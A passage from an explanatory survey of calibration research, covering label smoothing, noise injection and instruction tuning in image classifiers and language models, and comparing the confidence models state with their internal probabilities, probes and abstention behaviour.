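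For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the ECE from 3.36% to 0.54%. Using a later, more accurate copy as the reference lowered it only to 2.14%, so it matters when the copy is taken. On corrupted CIFAR images, the method had a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every strength of corruption. It also slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar images, raising the AUROC by an average of 1.31 percentage points over four pairs of datasets. A uniform reduction in confidence would not improve detection.

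The researchers also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. They then tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge and two other question sets. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.54 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
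| Label smoothing | 3.83 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| Mixup | 6.16 | 17.85 | 6.14 | 23.78 |
| Early uncertainty | 1.67 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, anchoring to early uncertainty roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was lower (77.6% against 79.8%), so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. But its ECE on both datasets was still several times larger than on ARC-Easy, so confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling and does not show whether the model is better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones on the new questions.

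### Does noise-based calibration collapse under shift?

The label smoothing results in this table give some support to the claim that calibration from training noise collapses when the data change. Smoothing cut the ECE by two fifths on ARC-Easy, but the gain vanished on ARC-Challenge and only part of it remained on CommonsenseQA. On SciQ, the result depends on how the answers are binned. Smoothing has a lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning with bins of equal width, but a higher one (7.65% against 6.64%) when each bin holds the same number of answers.

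Dropout on TinyImageNet is a clearer example of a calibration gain that reverses when the data change. In experiments by Ferianc and colleagues, dropout reduced the ECE by more than a third on the original images compared with training without noise, but doubled it on corrupted images and quadrupled it on sketches.

The calibration gains often last when the shift is milder. On SVHN's house-number images, mixup cut the ECE from 13.1% to 2.8%, and on corrupted versions of those images it cut the ECE from 15.6% to 3.5%. The corruptions raised the mixup network's error rate by less than four percentage points, so confidence that matched its accuracy on the original images still came close to matching it on the corrupted ones.

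Ferianc and colleagues found similar stability on tables of data, such as census records. Label smoothing, dropout, and the combination of shrinking and disturbing the weights during training were among the best methods for calibration on both original and altered tables, and Kendall's tau between the two ECE rankings averaged 0.90. The researchers kept the changes mild enough that a simple classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known case, would still give the same answer more than 99% of the time.

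After the data shifted, the calibration advantage over ordinary training appeared or grew, rather than collapsing, for label smoothing on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for smoothing with entropy regularisation under natural shifts. But the same would happen for any network that started with lower confidence, and under the natural shifts the advantage disappeared after recalibration. These gains are useful to someone who cannot recalibrate and expects accuracy to fall, but they are not evidence of honest uncertainty.

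A fairer test would recalibrate the noisy and the ordinary network on the same familiar data, then compare their risk-coverage curves on the shifted data. Xia and colleagues came close to this in their test with added sketches. The smoothed network accepted more errors at high confidence than the ordinary one, even though smoothing had the best ECE on the TinyImageNet sketches.

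## Smoothing and noise in language models

A language model is also a classifier. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, chooses among about 256,000 tokens. Training minimises the cross-entropy at each position, with the token that comes next as the correct class. Engineers can therefore smooth a language model's labels or disturb its activations, as they do with image networks.

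Multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to measure. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. If these are 0.54, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, they add up to 0.72, because the reply could also begin some other way. Dividing 0.54 by 0.72 gives a confidence of 0.75 in A. Most studies of smoothing in language models take such questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects.

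### Why instruction tuning raises confidence

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a model's answers at 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce the cross-entropy loss, and a large network can easily learn such a correction. Engineers also stop training a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise, whereas they often train image classifiers past that point because accuracy is still improving.

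A base model can also be well calibrated on questions it answers poorly, if its confidence is low too. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), base models answered questions about cause and effect with only 30% to 35% confidence, which was consistent with their poor accuracy. One of them, Pythia-7B, had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for its instruction-tuned version, Dolly-v2-7B.

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on good replies to instructions, often followed by training on rewards or on people's preferences between replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. On MMLU, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the ECE rose by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the formatting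 that separates the user's messages from the model's, raised the ECE by another 2.7 points.

Training on rewards encourages certainty even when the rewards are accurate. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, answer B has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that answers A with probability q earns an average of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when q = 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that the models used to score replies give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model never loses points by guessing.

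Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so by this reasoning it should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B with free-form questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences.

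But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two results may be compatible, because cross-entropy favours calibration only on data like the training data, and Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned their models on instructions but tested them on exam questions.

### Label smoothing during fine-tuning

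Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on three collections of instructions, once with ordinary labels and once with a smoothing share of 0.1. The table shows MMLU results without and with smoothing. The accuracies are for the models tuned on Tulu3.

| Model | Accuracy, Tulu3 | ECE, Tulu3 | ECE, OpenHermes | ECE, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.134 → 0.094 |
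| Llama3-8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.113 → 0.073 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 | 0.343 → 0.125 |

Smoothing reduced the ECE in every case and hardly changed accuracy. It also reduced the ECE on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which smoothing did not help language models generalise better, so calibration is the main reason to use it.

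The smoothed targets do not directly teach the model to spread its probability over the four options. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the correct token gets 0.9 and every other token gets about 0.0000004. If A were correct and the model matched this target, A would still get more than 99.999% of the total probability on the four options.

The improvement must therefore come from a broader effect on the logits. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove that smoothing acts, to within a constant, as a penalty on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Smaller gaps on the instruction data seem to carry over to the exam questions. A higher temperature also shrinks the gaps, but they do not include temperature scaling in their main comparison.

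Many memory-saving programs do not support label smoothing. With or without smoothing, a standard program needed 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients for 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B's vocabulary. An existing memory-saving program needed 1,164 MB but could not smooth the labels. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote one that can, and it needs the same 1,164 MB.

### Why smaller models gained less

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned 1B, 3B and 8B Llama 3 models on the same instructions. Smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8B model but helped the two smaller models much less. They attribute this difference to the hidden size, the number of values that the last layer converts into logits.

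If none of these values is larger than σ_h, and the last layer can stretch a vector by at most a factor σ_C, then the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h. The model is most confident when one logit stands above all the others and the others are equal. The gap is then about ρ√D, and with a vocabulary of |V| tokens the highest possible probability is about

1 / (1 + (|V| − 1)e^(−ρ√D))

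With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an assumed ρ of 0.25, the limit is 0.99 for the 8B model, which has a hidden size of 4,096, but only 0.39 for the 1B model, which has a hidden size of 2,048. Huang, Lu and Zeng conclude that small models with large vocabularies have little overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not explain the results well. A small model can learn larger weights, which raises ρ. The limit also applies to the whole vocabulary, not to the four options. In the 1B example, A's logit can still exceed those of B, C and D by 11.3, which gives A more than 99.99% of the probability shared among the four.

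Gemma2-2B also doesn't fit this explanation. Its hidden size is 2,304 and its vocabulary is twice as large, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table. Huang, Lu and Zeng point to its soft-capping, a function that keeps logits within fixed limits. But soft-capping shrinks logits, which by their own theorem should make high confidence harder to reach. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two model sizes in each of three families, and in every family the smaller model had the higher ECE after instruction tuning, contrary to the explanation. The cause of the weaker effect in the small Llama models is therefore still unclear.

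### Languages missing from the tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether smoothing also helps in languages that the instructions do not cover. They used two multilingual versions of MMLU, GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). The table gives the average ECE on GlobalMMLU, with arrows pointing from the value for ordinary tuning to the value with smoothing.

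| Model | Base model | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 → 0.044 | 0.185 → 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 → 0.043 | 0.066 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 → 0.032 | 0.073 → 0.038 |

Smoothing brought the expected calibration error (ECE) back to roughly the base model's level and never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The results on MMLU-ProX were less clear. Smoothing lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.159 to 0.153 after tuning on OpenHermes, and ordinary tuning lowered Mistral's ECE below the base model's.

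Instruction tuning raised the model's confidence on questions in Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, but left accuracy unchanged. Smoothing reduced the overconfidence, again without changing accuracy. By the fourth test in the background section, the training settings, rather than the model's knowledge, controlled its confidence on these questions.

### Fine-tuning on familiar material

A model's confidence also depends on whether the fine-tuning data teach it anything new. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on six equally sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration was best with only unknown questions and got worse as the share of known questions grew. It was already somewhat worse when one question in five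 was known.

When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, because the model could reduce its loss further only by becoming more certain of answers it already had right. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, against 0.77 for training on known questions, so the benefit went beyond lower confidence overall.

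Removing the known questions is not a reliable solution. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the data and smooths only the known examples:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly so that it picks up the format of the answers.
2. Calculate −log p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Treat the example as known if the result is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5, for instance, means that p must be above 0.61.
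3. Add label smoothing or a similar penalty to the known examples, and use ordinary cross-entropy for the others.
4. Update the threshold regularly, choosing the value that best separates the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

The table gives the ECE in per cent for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, using the label-smoothing version of CogCalib.

| Test questions | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | CogCalib |
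|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 |

CogCalib had the lowest ECE on all four sets, but the temperature scaling it was compared with may be a weak baseline. Temperature scaling reduced ECE surprisingly little on OpenBookQA, even though Wang, Shi and colleagues had fitted the temperature on questions of the same kind. Guo and colleagues had used the same method to cut a larger error to about 1%.

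Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CogCalib also reduced the ECE by a similar amount everywhere, between 8.6 and 11.1 points. Lowering all confidences by about ten points would produce much the same pattern. The remaining ECE still grew as the questions moved further from the training data.

Smoothing every example, or a random selection of the same size, gave lower accuracy and worse calibration than smoothing the examples CogCalib selects. But the method could still make the model's confidence worse at ranking errors below correct answers. It holds down the top logit only on examples the model gets right, which resembles the imbalance that Xia and colleagues found in ordinary label smoothing. CogCalib's main results cover only accuracy and ECE, so they cannot show whether this happens.

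### Noise during fine-tuning

Noise-augmented fine-tuning, or NoiseFiT, disturbs the model's activations instead of its labels. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, designed it to reduce false statements. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the same text with and without noise. For each layer, divide the average size of the activations by the average change that the noise causes.
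2. Choose a few layers, usually three, where this ratio is highest or lowest.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the activations of those layers. The noise is scaled to the typical spread of the activations and multiplied by e^H, where H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. If the model is choosing evenly among four tokens, this factor is 4.
4. Train the model to predict the correct token without noise, to give similar probabilities with noise, and to agree with itself across two noisy runs.

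Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 832 simple questions and answers written by another language model, Grok 3. On Mistral-7B, they compared 20 noise settings with fine-tuning without noise. On MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, 17 settings scored higher, and the best raised the score from 38.8 to 41.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only three scored higher and 16 scored lower. Reporting the best of 20 settings for each benchmark makes the noise look more helpful than it would be to an engineer who has to choose one setting in advance.

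Grok 3 also graded answers to 208 new prompts for false statements. Mistral-7B's score rose from 93.3% to 100% on causes of disease and from 81.2% to 88.2% on scientific discoveries, but fell in some other categories. These differences are imprecise because the 17 categories average only 12 prompts each.

None of these results measures confidence. A model can make fewer false statements and still be just as certain of the ones it makes. The fourth step rewards agreement across noisy runs whether or not the answer is right, so it could make wrong answers more stable too.

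### Noise while the model answers

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) uses the stability of a model's answers under noise to detect hallucinations. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds noise only while the model answers. A small disturbance often changes the answer when two tokens are nearly tied, but rarely does when the leading token is far more probable than the others. NoiseFiT, by contrast, uses noise during training to make a model less sensitive to it.

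The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one list of random values between 0 and a small limit, such as 0.07.
2. Add these values to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, using the same list for every layer and every token of the reply.
3. Generate a reply by sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat this with new random values until there are ten replies, then calculate the entropy of their final answers.

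If all ten replies give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If seven give the answer 3 and three give 4, the entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61. The system flags a question when the entropy passes a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested how well this entropy identified questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, first for ordinary sampling and then with noise. GSM8K contains school maths problems, CommonsenseQA multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA questions with free-form answers.

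| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4 → 57.1 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 → 78.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 75.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 → 79.3 | 67.6 → 69.1 | 73.4 → 75.1 |

The noise helped most on maths. Liu and colleagues suggest that its effects build up over the steps of a longer solution. In a test with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, accuracy was also higher among the answers left after rejecting the most uncertain ones.

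More scatter alone does not explain the gain. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise did not improve detection further, but adding noise at 0.8 did. Using the same noise in every layer also worked better than drawing new noise for each layer (82.7 against 80.2), because independent disturbances can partly cancel out. Dropout was less suitable for models trained without it. Switching off 1% of the outputs in the upper layers lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 70.1% to 67.5%.

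Liu and colleagues describe the noisy models as samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, so that their disagreement reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty. But an engineer sets the size of the noise, as with dropout at a fixed rate, and more training data would not automatically reduce it. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose the limit on the noise, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 0.11 across models and datasets. Even if the samples do not come from a correct posterior, their disagreement can still rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but it cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in all ten replies.

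Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, use noise to train a separate measure of confidence. A strong model gets nearly all the available questions right, which leaves few errors to learn from, so they weaken a copy of the model with dropout or by making it unlearn some of the answers. They train a probe on the copy's activations to predict when the copy will answer easy questions correctly, then use the probe on the original model, whose answers stay the same. On hard science questions, these probes were clearly better calibrated than probes trained without the artificial uncertainty, and they lost little on easy ones.

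### Ranking errors and free-form answers

The smoothing studies mostly measure ECE on multiple-choice questions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how well confidence ranks outputs, and whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes this. The researchers tested six models on translation, question answering and maths, with 12 ways of calculating confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples. They scored each ranking by rejecting the least confident outputs first and tracking the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

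Fine-tuning worsened the ranking in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and improved it in 104 (47 significant). Confidence based on token probabilities tended to become too high, while confidence based on agreement among samples tended to become too low. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. A score that ranked errors well before fine-tuning therefore may not do so afterwards.

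These experiments did not include label smoothing. The closest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues' film-review classifier, which made fewer errors with smoothing, but its confidence scores were worse at separating those errors from correct predictions. Comparing risk-coverage curves for language models tuned with and without smoothing would directly test whether the same happens in language models.

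The smoothing studies measured only token probabilities, not the confidence that models state. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback changed stated confidence. Huang and colleagues note that whether a stated number reflects a model's real confidence is still poorly understood. Smoothing may not change that number. If it lowers the probability of the token "90" from 0.8 to 0.6, "90" is still the most likely token, and a model that always picks the most likely token will still report 90% confidence.

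## Whether a language model's stated confidence matches its internal signals

A language model generates its stated confidence one token at a time, like the rest of its text, so the number need not match the probability the model assigned to its answer. Users usually see only the stated number, because companies often hide their models' probabilities and activations.

Researchers can make three comparisons:

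- stated confidence with correctness, to find out whether users can rely on the number;
- stated confidence with internal confidence, to find out whether the number reports a signal inside the model;
- internal confidence with correctness, to find out whether the model has a useful signal to report.

Two good results do not guarantee a third. If stated confidence has a correlation of rₛ with being right, and internal confidence has one of rᵢ, the correlation between the two signals can be anything between

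rₛrᵢ − √((1 − rₛ²)(1 − rᵢ²)) and rₛrᵢ + √((1 − rₛ²)(1 − rᵢ²))

If a model's stated confidence and its internal signal each have a correlation of 0.4 with correctness, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. Both could therefore help to find errors while being uncorrelated with each other. The stated confidence could also match the internal signal exactly and share all its mistakes.

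### Three ways to read internal confidence

The simplest internal signal is the probability a model gives its answer, which the previous section covered for multiple-choice questions. For a written answer, researchers can average the probabilities of its tokens, or multiply them to get the probability of the whole phrase. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.80 and the product is about 0.50. Both figures depend partly on wording, because a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris but split it between "Paris" and "It is Paris".

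Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, reduces this effect of wording. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Sample five replies to the same question.
2. Use a second language model to group the replies that mean the same.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group.
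4. Average the negative logarithms of these sums over the groups.

If |C| is the number of groups and p(Cᵢ) is the total for group i, the result is

SE = −(1/|C|) Σᵢ log p(Cᵢ)

Suppose the sample contains "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It is Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with a total of 0.6, and "Lyon" forms another with 0.1. The semantic entropy is then 1.41. Without "Lyon" it would be 0.51. Higher semantic entropy means less confidence, but it is not a probability, so researchers can only check whether it falls as the stated confidence rises.

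A probe learns to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed, record its activations on questions with known answers, and fit a small classifier such as

confidence = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. A long text has one list of activations per token. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tried three ways of combining them: a plain average, an average with learned weights, and a table of how pairs of learned features vary together.

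A probe needs labelled answers, which gives it an advantage over a stated confidence that nobody has recalibrated.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers averaged these ratings and the internal signal over each combination of task, model and prompt, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. On single questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, which corresponds to about 2% shared variance.

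Much of the agreement between the averages arose because instruction-tuned models tended to score higher than base models on both signals. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. A user who wants to know which answers to check needs the two signals to agree on individual questions.

The table compares the two kinds of model on the classification tasks.

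| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (P = 0.054). The difference in ECE is much clearer, and is in the same direction as the overconfidence in answer probabilities traced to tuning in the previous section.

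A model's stated confidence can track an internal signal only if the stated number varies. Some smaller base models gave 8 or 10 as their confidence for nearly everything. In larger instruction-tuned models, the answer probabilities were often close to 1, which left little variation for stated confidence to match. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because many different internal states lead to the same number. In models that used a wider range of numbers, stated confidence correlated more strongly with answer probability but also differed from it more.

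Weak agreement therefore does not always mean that the stated confidence is wrong. Zhang and colleagues stress that answer probabilities are often miscalibrated and do not count as ground truth. Strong agreement can also mislead. On Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings, the two signals agreed well even though accuracy was low. The researchers suspect that confidence depended on how familiar a spelling looked.

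A poorly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking answers. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a vote weighted by the model's 0–10 scores.

### Probes on forecasts

The answer probability is only one signal inside a model, and the activations may contain others. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on models that read news articles and forecast events. They trained probes on the activations to predict whether a forecast would turn out right, then compared the probes' predictions with the probabilities the models stated.

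| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities on all three models. When Eternis-Forecaster 8B stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right 44% of the time. But its probe ranked errors no better than the model's stated probabilities did. Recalibrating those probabilities on the probe's training labels might have closed much of the calibration gap, so this result alone does not show that the activations contain more information about errors than the stated probabilities do.

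The two GLM models, which the researchers had not trained for forecasting, provide better evidence because their probes also ranked errors better. However, a model sometimes wrote its answer or probability in the middle of its reasoning, where the probe could detect it. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

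They found a larger difference on competition mathematics. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on easier problems had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best signal that did not use activations. On a version of the model they had trained to state better confidence, the probe still ranked answers better (0.929 against 0.865). But the stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

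Stated forecasts and activations did share some information. Sarfati and colleagues made 1,792 changes to the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, each time removing a single article or inserting a false one. The stated forecast and the probe's output moved in the same direction after 84% of the changes. This figure compares two versions of the same question, whereas the correlation of 0.135 compares different questions and comes from other models.

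Written reasoning contributed little to stated confidence. The researchers made a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On the main test set, its average stated confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of the questions. A long explanation before a confidence score is therefore weak evidence that the model based the score on it.

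### Damaged photographs

Models that answer questions about images show a larger gap between the confidence they state and the probabilities they assign to their answers. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two such models, each with about two billion parameters, on 100 photographs of food. The study used the original photographs and versions damaged in six ways, including blur, glare, heavy compression and low light, each at three strengths.

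Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table compares this confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
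| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model gave only about one wrong answer in 100 on the original photographs, so those results are weak evidence by themselves. It made 7 to 13 errors on each of the blurred, low-resolution and overexposed sets, and its token probability separated these errors from correct answers much better than its stated confidence did.

In severe low light, accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and the token probability by 6. The token probability's AUROC was then consistent with guessing. Fitting a temperature on the original photographs worsened calibration in severe low light, raising the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The token probability was useful only while the model could still mostly recognise the food.

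The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a numerical confidence. Its token probability also detected errors, but less reliably, and its AUROC fell to 0.54 in severe low light. A system that may receive dark photographs needs a separate image-quality check, as Ferdous recommends.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can find a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use. It may even pick up something as simple as the topic of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, checked for this in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probes used activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree.

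Each probe, taken at the earliest layer where it worked, was compared with a simple classifier based only on which words the question contained. On factual questions, the probe failed to beat this classifier in 9 of 11 tests, so it may have been detecting types of question that tend to be hard. On school maths problems, the probe beat the classifier in all four tests, so the activations there held information that the words alone did not provide.

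To find out which internal signals a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly with the open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave it a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions for rating its confidence. The table describes what happened when they intervened at that line break.

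| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations, or subtracted it | Stated confidence rose or fell |
| Patching | Replaced the answer with uninformative average values, then restored the original activations at the line break | Confidence dropped to the lowest class, then partly recovered |
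| Swapping | Inserted activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one | Stated confidence fell |
| Blocking | Stopped the last token of the prompt from reading the line break | About 21% of ratings changed, against about 10% for a control |

Replacing the activations at the line break with those from another question moved the rating towards that question's confidence, while swaps between two high-confidence questions had little effect. This suggests that the line break holds information about confidence. If it held only details of the answer, even swaps between two high-confidence questions would have disturbed the rating.

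The effects at the line break peaked at about layers 21 to 26, while those at the last token of the prompt peaked later, at about layers 30 to 35. Blocking the last token's direct access to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence just after the answer, before it processes the request for a rating, and retrieves it later. Patching produced only partial recovery, so the rating probably has other sources too. The blocking effect appeared only with a short prompt, since the information could take other routes with the longer one.

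The same experiments confirm the objection to probes, because probes could decode both correctness and confidence at positions where steering and patching had no effect on the confidence rating.

Stated confidence and answer probabilities may also agree so weakly because the stated rating draws on more than token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The rating was still worse at finding errors than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

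### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

A model might compute a confidence and use it only when someone asks for a rating. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether confidence also affects the decision to answer at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

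1. The model answered every question, and the researchers recorded its answer probability and its stated confidence.
2. It saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered its activations while it chose.
4. They told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold.

GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy near 63.7%, while an ideal selective classifier would have reached 100%.

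The model's answer probability from the first phase predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or how easily a search could find relevant text. When that probability was about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

The third phase provides the causal evidence. The researchers took the average activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average on 25 where the preference was weak. They then added small multiples of this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted them, while it chose between answering and abstaining. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

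This shows that something along that direction influences whether Gemma abstains, but not that the direction represents a belief about being right. The researchers chose the questions by comparing the probability of an answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a readiness to answer.

The analysis of how steering works has a similar weakness. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of steering's effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the other options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma picked its most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention almost by definition makes it abstain less.

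In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds, as instructed, but it did not apply the thresholds literally. When its answer probability was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

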